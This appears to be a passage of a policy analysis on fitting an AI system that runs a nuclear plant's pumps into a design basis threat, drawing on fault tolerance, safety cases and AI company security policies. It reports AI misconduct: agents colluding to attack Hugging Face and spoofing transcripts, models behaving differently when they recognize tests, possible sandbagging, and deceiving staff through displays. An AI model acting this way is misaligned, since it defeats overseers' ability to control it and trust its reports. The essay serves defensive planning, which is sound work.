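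Next they collate its attributes. The table compares the entries they could write with those for the Highland Front.

| Attribute | Highland Front | AI system | Source for the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | As many copies as the available computers can run | List of computers |
| Insider help | A guard who supplies information | It is an active insider | Plant drawings and account permissions |
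| Motive (not on the form) | Political | Unknown | None that is reliable |
| Persistence | Repeated attacks | As long as it is running | Operating schedule |
| Skill | Commercial software | At least what it has shown in tests | Test results |

Copying a model costs almost nothing once the computers are there, so officials can set a maximum number of copies only by counting computers. That number is less useful than it would be for armed attackers, because ten gunmen are more dangerous than five since they can fight in more places, while copies of an AI are dangerous largely because they are alike.

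Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that any given worker is disloyal, and the plant requires three workers to approve an important change. If they are independent, the chance that all three are disloyal is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. Now suppose three copies of one model replace them, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that training has left the model with a harmful aim. All three copies would probably share that aim, so the chance stays close to 1 in 100, ten thousand times higher. (Copies with different instructions or experience may behave differently, which would lower the figure somewhat.)

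The three regulators raise the same problem with faults, noting that an AI installed at several reactors could fail at all of them for the same reason. A fleet with one human overseer would be especially exposed. If alarms went off at twenty reactors at once and the overseer needed five minutes to check each, the last reactor would wait 95 minutes.

**Insider help.** Its job gives Tarvonia's AI the access, authority and knowledge of the plant that make a human insider dangerous. It does not have to recruit anyone or get past the gate, and it starts inside most of the plant's barriers.

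The usual measures against insiders fit an AI system badly. A new version of a model has no work history to check. Under the NRC's proposal for small reactors, staff would watch one another for "character or actions" suggesting that somebody cannot be trusted, and the agency mentions traits such as honesty, carelessness and apathy. People have long practice at reading these traits in each other, but nobody has shown which of them, if any, would precede harmful behaviour by an AI trained to sound helpful. The NRC also warns that this kind of observation may work less well in a small, close-knit staff, and a plant controlled by an AI would probably have a small staff.

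Deterrence is just as doubtful. A human insider who expects to be identified risks losing her job and her freedom. An operator can switch an AI off or have it retrained, but has no good evidence that the threat of either would change how the AI behaves when nobody is watching.

Officials look for a motive in human groups because it helps them predict who will attack. A harmful AI might have no motive for them to find. Somebody could have tampered with its training, or the training could have produced an aim that its developers did not intend. It could also do harm while pursuing the target its operator gave it. The three regulators describe a mild case, involving no hostility, in which an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip shuts down the reactor, and the safety systems have to work more often than they should.

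That last case also fits neither the security rules nor the safety rules well. Radiological sabotage is a deliberate act, while safety engineers usually treat equipment failures as random. Suppose Tarvonia's AI let the cooling system deteriorate because that was the best way to meet an output target. Its errors would not be random, because they would follow from the target, but it is debatable whether they would be deliberate. The security team might leave the problem to the safety team, whose estimates of failure rates are based on worn pumps and broken valves.

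**Persistence.** A human insider gets tired, changes jobs and loses her nerve. An AI can keep trying for as long as it runs, although how much this helps depends on whether anybody notices the failures. Suppose each harmful attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If failed attempts leave no trace, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If each attempt also has a 1 in 100 chance of alerting the staff, and they switch the system off at the first alert, the chance that it ever succeeds is

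0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09

or about 1 in 11, however long it runs. The officials can therefore deal with persistence, provided that the operator can show how often staff would notice.

Skill is the entry in the design basis threat that cannot be completed. That entry must state the most the attacker can do, but test results show only what the AI system did on the tasks it was given.

The same gap exists for human attackers, since past attacks also show only the least a group can do. But officials know a lot about people in general. They know roughly what ten trained soldiers can carry, how fast they can cut through a door and what weapons are for sale. When Tarvonia's officials assumed that the Front could send more people than it ever had, they were extrapolating from its record within well-understood limits. Officials have no comparable knowledge of what a new AI model might do with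 plant equipment, and the models available for comparison are all older and mostly weaker.

The procedure therefore stops giving a useful answer at its second task, when the officials collate the attributes. The third task, adjusting for policy, cannot repair this, because the officials need an initial estimate before they can add a margin for caution. They could write "as skilled as the best human expert", and the operator could design against that. But unlike the number of gunmen, which at least started from a record, this entry would be a guess with no evidence of how wrong it might be.

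Outside computer attackers' skill also has no clear upper limit, but a device that lets data out but not in stops them however good they are. The AI is already behind that device and has permission to send commands to the pumps, so the device does not stop it.

### What testing can establish

Tests are quite good at finding ordinary faults. If a system makes no harmful decision in n independent trials that resemble real operation, its rate of harmful decisions is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, that bound is about 1 in 1,000. But a system that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, so this result is still compatible with a harmful decision on most days.

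An operator can run more trials, but the calculation works only if the system behaves in the plant as it did in the tests. The three regulators give ordinary reasons why it might not: conditions at the plant may differ from those in the laboratory, equipment changes over time, and an AI that keeps learning can soon make earlier results obsolete.

Measuring the most a system can do is harder. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also estimates time horizons, but uses a 50 percent success rate where AISI uses 80 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours. An official who wanted an upper limit would learn only that it was at least 16 hours. METR could write longer tasks, but somebody would have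 to measure how long people take to do them, and by then new models may be too capable for those tasks to measure.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and the AI company OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognized the tests.

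Human operators also know when they are taking an examination. The NRC prohibits anything that would compromise their examinations, but it doesn't have to hide that they are examinations. A candidate who wants the job will do her best, so the result is a fair measure of her competence. But an AI system with a harmful aim might benefit from failing a test of how much harm it could do. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the system could do little harm, unless the testers can rule out that it held back. This does not mean that models commonly hold back.

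### Whether copies would work together

An operator might respond by having several AI systems do the work and check each other, as people do under the two-person rule. An incident in July 2026 is a reason for caution about relying on this. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

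OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a separate closed-off computing environment. They found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it. About 700 agents joined the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* on the Italian website noze.

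This bears on Tarvonia's form in two places. The agents apparently attacked the company to learn how the scoring program worked, a motive no threat assessment would have listed. They also cooperated despite being separated, though nobody had told them to. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Investigators at Doel 4 lacked reliable badge records, whereas investigators at a plant that relied on an AI's own logs might have plenty of records and still not know what had happened.

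The evidence has clear limits. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software and was scoring them on it, so they had the skills and a shared reason to use them. An AI that runs pumps would not have the same skills or the same shared reason. About 500 agents apparently did not join the attack, and one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to an excerpt quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A commenter there also criticized OpenAI for the restrictive terms it set for the investigators' access.

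The agents that stayed out give some hope that agents could check each other. If 58 percent of a group would join a conspiracy and a plant picked two at random to check each other, both would be willing about 34 percent of the time. The remaining pairs would include at least one unwilling agent. But an unwilling agent protects the plant only if it raises the alarm, and it could decline to take part without reporting the others. Copies in a plant might also split in different proportions, since they would share one job and perhaps the same instructions.

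### Arguing that the system is unable to do harm

Companies in dangerous industries often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have adapted the idea to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument. The simplest is inability, the claim that a system could not cause a disaster even if it tried. The others rely on controls around the system, on evidence that it is trustworthy, or on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

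An inability argument suits nuclear security well in principle, because it would supply the limit on the AI's capabilities that the design basis threat is missing. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues (2024) describe how such an argument might work for computer attacks. The developer identifies the ways the model could cause serious harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of each, and shows that the model fails them.

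The conclusion holds only if the list of ways to cause harm omits nothing important. Each test must be no harder than causing the harm itself, or a model could fail the test and still do the damage. The testers must also get the model's best performance, with the tools and time it would have in use. The finding lasts only until someone changes the model, its tools or its access.

These conditions are manageable for a limited system. Suppose Tarvonia has a small program that estimates when a pump's bearing will wear out. It receives vibration readings and can only produce a date, so the worst it can do is give the wrong one. An engineer can list the consequences of a wrong date and make sure the pump gets an ordinary inspection regardless of the program's estimate.

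The AI that runs the pumps is much harder to bound, because the operator installed it for its competence. Its job is to start and stop pumps, so it can stop a cooling pump. Any system competent enough to be given the controls could probably do harm with them.

The operator could still make a narrower claim, that the AI could not do harm without people noticing in time. In the earlier example, a crew at Tarvonia's plant had to start connecting a portable pump within three hours of losing cooling, so the operator would have to show that the AI could not conceal the loss for that long. Testers could try to find out, but if the staff learn the state of the pumps only from the AI's displays, the answer depends on how well it can deceive them, which is the ability that a test is least likely to reveal. A gauge that the AI cannot alter would make the argument far stronger, but it would then rest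 on the gauge and no longer on the AI's lack of skill.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely less on inability arguments as models become more capable. An operator who bought an AI system because of such an argument would therefore have to check whether the argument still held for each new version, and have an alternative ready in case it did not.

### Reasons not to plan for it

A sceptical engineer at Tarvonia's plant could object that plenty of AI systems are easy to bound. The bearing program cannot scheme, because it cannot represent the plant, its staff or a plan. A larger model can be frozen so that it no longer learns, and the operator can then spend as long as it likes testing the same model before switching it on. On this view, an AI system becomes an unbounded adversary only if somebody connects the newest general-purpose model to a reactor, and the regulators' advice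 to use the simplest suitable technology already rules that out.

The objection is right about limited programs, which need ordinary engineering checks and don't belong in the DBT. It is partly right about frozen models, since freezing helps with the third condition of the bounded-adversary assumption, that the limit will hold until the next review. Freezing does less for the first condition, that somebody can know the limit. Even a model with only ten sensors, each showing one of 100 readings, has 100^10 possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. A frozen general-purpose model's abilities also depend on the tools and information people give it, which can change while the model stays the same.

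Operators would also be under pressure not to keep a model frozen. The three regulators point out that a model's data can become outdated as a plant changes, which degrades its performance until someone retrains it. The retrained model then needs a new assessment. An operator can avoid much of this by choosing a model only as capable as the job requires, which is good advice but gives up some of the benefits companies want from AI.

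The engineer next argues that an AI's intelligence doesn't matter if the plant controls what equipment it can operate. A system that could outwit every security expert in the country still cannot close a valve if no wire, network or motor connects it to that valve. Planners have spent years worrying about what attackers know, but the safety of the fuel depends on whether water flows through the pipe.

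This is the best of the objections, and it suggests that a planner should try to limit what the AI can affect when its skill has no known maximum. But people can carry out an AI's instructions too. An assistant with no connection to any equipment can tell a technician to close a valve, or leave a step out of the procedure she follows. The three regulators warn that staff may come to trust a system that is usually right and stop checking it. Their example of reduced turbine maintenance involves no direct control. A list of what the AI can affect therefore has to include the staff who act on its advice, the documents it writes and the other software that uses its results. Drawing up this list is much harder than drawing a wiring diagram, but still easier than finding the upper limit of the AI's skill.

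Finally, the engineer could point out that other dangers are far more likely. A flood disabled Fukushima's generators, a person opened the valve at Doel 4, and soldiers captured Zaporizhzhia. An AI controller would be much more likely to misread a sensor than to turn against its operator, and a criminal might misuse it long before it did anything on its own. Money spent defending against a hypothetical adversary could have bought cameras or better training for the guards. AI may also make plants safer by keeping workers out of hazardous areas, and an exaggerated fear of it would lead to deaths if it delayed such uses.

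The ranking is probably correct, though nobody has the data to say by how much. It is a good reason to keep funding guards and cameras, and a plant that uses AI only to search its documents should not spend much on the possibility that the AI becomes an adversary. It is a weaker reason to ignore that possibility when an operator is deciding whether to give a capable AI control of the cooling. At that stage, many of the useful precautions cost little extra because the operator needs them for ordinary faults anyway. A conventional device that blocks an unsafe command will do so whether the AI sent it because of a software error, on a criminal's instructions or in pursuit of an aim of its own.

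The two approaches lead to different designs mainly where the operator relies on backups. An engineer who expected only random faults might install a second copy of the AI to take over from the first, because independent faults rarely coincide. An engineer who allowed for a hostile system would want a simple backup controller that did not use the model. That controller would also protect the plant from a software error that two copies of the AI would share, which is a much more likely problem than hostility.

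## What can be bounded in place of the attacker's ability

A backup controller that does not use the AI model works however capable the model is, so its designer does not have to specify the model's skill. Similarly, a cap on the fuel in a small reactor limits the harm an attacker can do, whatever the attacker's skill. Computer scientists also face attackers whose skill nobody can measure, and they usually limit something else, such as what the attacker can access or how many parts of the system she controls. More recently, AI developers and their advisers have ranked attackers by what they can spend.

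### Limiting what the attacker can reach

In the early 1980s the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls an entire network and can intercept, block, alter or invent any message. Her only limit is that she cannot break the ciphers, so without the right key she can neither read an encrypted message nor forge a signed one.

Suppose Tarvonia's control room sends the message "start pump 2" over such a network. If the message has no protection, the attacker can write her own. If the operator adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, she cannot forge a message, but she can record a genuine one and send it again later. A serial number in each message prevents this, because the pump ignores any message whose number it has already received. The engineer does not need to know how clever the attacker is, because under the model she can already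 make every move that does not require the key.

The attacker can still block every message, and no cipher prevents that. The pump therefore needs to do something safe when messages stop arriving, such as continue to run.

The Dolev-Yao model fails if the attacker gets the key or breaks the cipher. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. An attacker trying a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, or about a billion years with ten thousand times as much computing power. More computing power alone therefore makes little difference. A mathematical shortcut would make a difference, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. The model still includes a judgement about the attacker's ability, but a narrow one that thousands of specialists have tested in public for decades.

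A model of an attacker in a plant must cover physical interactions between equipment as well as messages. A controller with no connection to a temperature sensor may still change the sensor's reading by running the ventilation in the same room. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer (2016), in *CPDY*, extended the Dolev-Yao model to such cases by adding channels for mechanical, chemical and electrical interactions, and considered rules for location and distance. With an example set of these rules, they could formally derive physical attacks that engineers had found only by experiment or with detailed models of the process.

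The method finds only the interactions that someone has written rules for. According to the survey of attacker models in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), the extended model treats physical interactions as abstract links between components. An engineer can use it to learn that the ventilation affects the sensor, but would need ordinary physics to calculate by how many degrees.

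The operator determines the reach of the AI system that might run Tarvonia's pumps and turbine by first listing the things and people the system can affect directly. The operator then adds whatever those things and people can affect, and repeats this step until nothing new appears.

| Direct reach | What the AI can do | What that reaches next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling pumps | Start, stop or change speed | Pressure and temperature throughout the cooling system |
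| Turbine | Raise or lower output | The power grid, and the reactor if the turbine trips |
| Control room display | Show readings and advice | The two supervisors, and everything they can operate |
| Maintenance schedule | Add, delay or drop a job | Technicians, and every device they service |

The last two rows cover far more of the plant than the first two. If the technicians also service the backup controller, the AI can reach it through them even though the two aren't connected. The operator could remove the controller from the list by having someone else schedule and check that work.

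A list like this is wrong if even one entry is incomplete. If it has 40 links, and the engineers have a 99 percent chance of describing each one fully, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent, assuming that the mistakes are independent. An ordinary attacker might never find an omission, but a capable AI system with plenty of time is more likely to, so the attacker's skill still matters wherever the list is wrong.

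Defenders can also limit how fast an attacker can take what they reach. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), considers this as a defence against the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so if a device let out only 10 kilobytes a second, stealing each terabyte would take about three years. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

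A limit on data gives less protection to short secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valuable research idea can leak in a brief conversation. A data limit would do even less for Tarvonia's pumps, since an order to stop one can be extremely short. The plant could instead limit how fast its equipment can respond. If a mechanical governor lets a pump slow by at most 5% of full speed per minute, a pump at full speed takes at least 20 minutes to stop, whoever gave the order. The delay helps only if somebody notices within those 20 minutes and can override the order.

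### Limiting how many parts the attacker holds

Some equipment has to communicate with almost everything else, so its reach is hard to restrict. Engineers can instead accept that some parts will go bad and limit how many. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army whose generals communicate only by messenger. Some of them are traitors, who may do anything, including telling different generals different things. All the loyal generals must still follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be his. A computer system that meets the equivalent conditions is called Byzantine fault tolerant.

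If n is the number of generals and f the number of traitors, the loyal generals can succeed only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

One traitor therefore requires four generals, and two require seven.

Three computers are not enough to guarantee agreement when one is dishonest, even though the two honest ones outnumber it. Suppose computer A at Tarvonia's plant reads a pressure gauge and reports to computers B and C, which then compare what they received. B receives "high" from A, but C reports that A sent it "normal". Either C's report is false or A sent them different readings, and B can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. B has to accept A's reading, because A may be honest. By the same reasoning, C has to accept A's reading when A sends it "normal". If A is the dishonest one, B and C end up with different readings.

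A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send one another the values they received from A, and each takes the majority of its three values. If D sends false values, B still receives "high" from both A and C. If A sends false values, B, C and D all have the same three values and reach the same answer. That answer may be wrong, because agreement among computers cannot correct a bad gauge. Lamport and colleagues note that a system also needs several separate input devices for that.

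Six computers cannot tolerate two traitors, because three computers cannot tolerate one. If six could tolerate two, then three could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six.

Extra tolerance requires many more messages. With the paper's basic method, agreeing on one reading takes 9 messages among four computers and 156 among seven, although the computers can combine many of them. The method also assumes that each computer knows which computer sent each message. In practice, that means fixed lines between the computers, which an inspector can trace.

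If the computers can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the working computers can agree however many of the others are faulty. Lamport and colleagues say that a fairly simple signing calculation is enough to guard against false signatures produced by random malfunction. Against what they call "malicious intelligence", signing becomes a problem in cryptography, so the defence again depends on the attacker being unable to break a cipher.

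### Two votes out of four

Many reactors use a simpler kind of counting to trigger a shutdown. Four channels, each with its own sensors, monitor for dangerous conditions, and the reactor trips (shuts down automatically) if at least two of them signal a trip. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, on two reactors planned in Texas, describes a protection system with four redundant divisions of sensors, logic and actuators, plus two divisions of manual controls. A vote is enough because the channels do not have to agree on one gauge's reading.

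Suppose a reactor trips when k of its n channels call for it. An attacker can then do two things:

- To block a trip that the reactor needs, she must silence n − k + 1 channels.
- To cause a trip that it does not need, she must send false signals from k channels.

| Rule | Silenced channels that block a needed trip | False signals that cause an unneeded one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
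| 2 of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of channels, a designer can make one kind of attack harder only by making the other easier. Two-out-of-four favours safety, because the remaining two channels can still shut the reactor down if an attacker silences two. But an attacker needs only two false signals to cause an unnecessary shutdown, in which the company loses some electricity.

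These results do not help if one adversary controls every channel. Suppose four copies of one AI model ran the four channels and shared a harmful aim. They could silence all four channels, when three would be enough, or send four false signals, when two would be enough. Adding channels would not help, because the model would run those too. The generals' formula does not help either, because f equals n when every part is a traitor, and no number of parts satisfies n ≥ 3n + 1.

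An operator should therefore count channels that could fail or turn hostile together as one, so the total may be lower than the number of channels on the drawing. If one supplier's model runs two of the four channels and another supplier's model runs the other two, either model alone could cause an unneeded trip but not block a needed one. A model that runs three channels can block a trip, and so can a technician who calibrates three.

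Ordinary protection systems also have shared parts. In a review of a Westinghouse system, the NRC identified comparators as the main component common to all the analogue channels, and input relays and logic cards as common parts of the logic cabinet. However, the system's sensors measured different quantities, and its trip breakers had two different opening mechanisms. An attacker who knew of a flaw in the comparators might affect every analogue channel but would still face the different sensors and breaker mechanisms.

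### Ranking attackers by their resources

RAND took the more familiar approach of describing the attackers. After interviewing 32 experts, its researchers sorted operations against AI companies into five classes, called operational capacities, and matched each with a security level meant to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions and apply them to research ideas as well as model weights.

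| Class | People and time | Budget | Some measures at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Outside security reviews, guarded data centres |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months; or one insider with fewer resources | $1 million | Insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
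| 4. Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Isolated storage, four independent layers |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

This is close to a DBT for AI companies, but it specifies a number of people and a budget, whereas the nuclear regulations specify only "a cyber attack". It gives a company, its critics and a regulator a common vocabulary. If a company claims to meet the third level, an outside expert could dispute that claim.

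RAND describes the scale as cumulative, meaning each class can do everything the classes below it can. Insiders fit this poorly, because a disgruntled researcher has less money and skill than a crime syndicate but much better access. RAND put the two in the same class because defending against each takes a comparable investment, and its third level combines the measures needed for both. A company at the second level has no protection designed for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

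The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. Some thought the third security level would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the fifth class of attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that the fifth security level was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

A budget has the same weakness as a DBT written in hours of expert work, because better tools let attackers do more with the same amount. If an AI system could do an hour of expert work for $1 (an invented price), the $10,000 budget of a class 2 attacker would buy 10,000 hours. That is about as much as ten people work in six months, which is the labour of a class 3 attacker. A defence built for class 2 would then face a much stronger attacker, even though the definitions had not changed.

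An AI system already inside a company's network has no obvious place on the scale, since it has an insider's access but no budget of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include AI systems as routes for an attack, but the attackers they rank are people. For example, a coding assistant might show confidential work to someone who isn't authorized to see it, or an adversary might tamper with a model's training so that it leaks secrets when triggered.

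### Which attackers AI developers plan for

AI companies write their own equivalents of the DBT. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its ASL-3 security standard, for models above certain danger thresholds, covered state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded both state programmes that specifically targeted the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources. The policy's stated reason for excluding them was that tests should confirm the model would not make them much more dangerous.

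Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from its security standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore appears not to cover part of RAND's third class, which includes senior researchers who turn against their employer. Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 the same month. It had not determined that the model needed the standard, but it could not rule that out.

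In 2006, government auditors raised the suspicion that limits on the defender had shaped the NRC's description of the threat. There is more reason to suspect this of Anthropic, because it wrote the standard, decided which attackers it covered, and had to meet it. But Anthropic published its change, whereas the NRC can change its secret description of attackers without telling the public.

Leaving state attackers out resembles the American rule that power companies need not defend against enemy states. In nuclear security, however, the state takes over when a threat exceeds what the operator must defend against. When Anthropic explained its rewritten policy in February 2026, it said it had expected some later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by state-level actors, to be "difficult or impossible" for one company. It had hoped to coordinate with governments by then, which is much weaker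 than having a contingency plan with soldiers assigned to it. Anthropic conceded that parts of its plan had not worked out.

OpenAI's policies classify models more than they classify attackers. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked the company to discuss which threats and actors it did and did not plan to withstand, as Anthropic had done.

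OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes three tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A second-tier model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, which may include the tests used to place it in that tier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It also treats capability test results as lower bounds, and has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold when OpenAI could not rule this out. Tarvonia's officials kept the Lantern ring in their DBT for much the same reason.

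Both companies have paid more attention in 2026 to the model itself as a possible adversary. In February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The company had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis, but found it increasingly hard to rule out confidently that the threshold had been crossed. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that finding and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported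 that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Monitoring and alignment both depend partly on how well the model can deceive people. Containment limits what the model can reach, and it failed for the agents that attacked Hugging Face because there were more connections than intended.

### Whether the limits can be checked

Replacing an assumed limit on the attacker's skill with another kind of limit helps an operator little if nobody can check the new limit, if ordinary work on the plant removes it, or if it still depends on a guess about that skill.

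| Limit | Can an inspector check it? | What happens during maintenance and updates? | What does it assume about ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Wires and permissions, yes; influence over people, only partly | Any new cable, account or software function may extend it | Nobody can break the ciphers, and staff will resist bad advice |
| Number of compromised parts | The number of parts, yes; what they have in common, with more difficulty | One person or program may touch every part | An attacker who takes one part cannot take the others in the same way |
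| Attacker's resources | No, because the attacker is unknown | Changes at the plant don't affect it, but the same money buys more each year | How much harm a given budget can do |

Poor maintenance can defeat a limit without any attacker. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically because neither of its two trip breakers opened when the signal came. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. Opening either breaker would have been enough, so the plant was able to tolerate the failure of one, but both failed together. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that receive the signal.

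Routine testing also changes how many bad channels the plant can tolerate. If a technician takes one of four channels out of service and the system ignores it, the rule becomes two out of three, and an attacker can block a trip by silencing two channels. If the technician leaves that channel signaling a trip, an attacker must still silence the other three to block one, but a single false signal now shuts the reactor down. An inspector should therefore ask how many bad channels the plant can tolerate in the weakest configuration that occurs in normal operation.

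Software updates can be worse, because an operator may install the same program on all four channels in one afternoon. If the program is faulty or hostile, the number of bad channels goes from zero to four. Updating one channel at a time, with a wait between updates, gives staff a chance to notice a problem, but it protects less against a program that works normally until a chosen date.

The hardest judgement is how far an AI system can influence the staff within its reach. This depends on how persuasive the system is, so putting "two supervisors" on the list can make a guess about persuasion look like a fact about the plant. There is no settled test to replace that guess. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It is mainly concerned with large influence campaigns, which are rather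 different from persuading one technician to close a valve.

The operator can avoid measuring persuasion by assuming that the AI controls everyone who relies on it, as Dolev and Yao assumed that the attacker controls the network. The operator then looks at what those people can do. Suppose 12 of Tarvonia's staff read the AI's messages and three of them could each disable the cooling alone. The operator can change those three people's permissions without knowing how persuasive the AI is.

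This assumption is harsh on the staff, most of whom would question a strange instruction. It also means that two people who must both approve an action count as one compromised part if they both rely on the AI's display. The two-person rule therefore protects the plant only if one of them gets information from elsewhere, such as a gauge the AI cannot alter, and has the authority to refuse.
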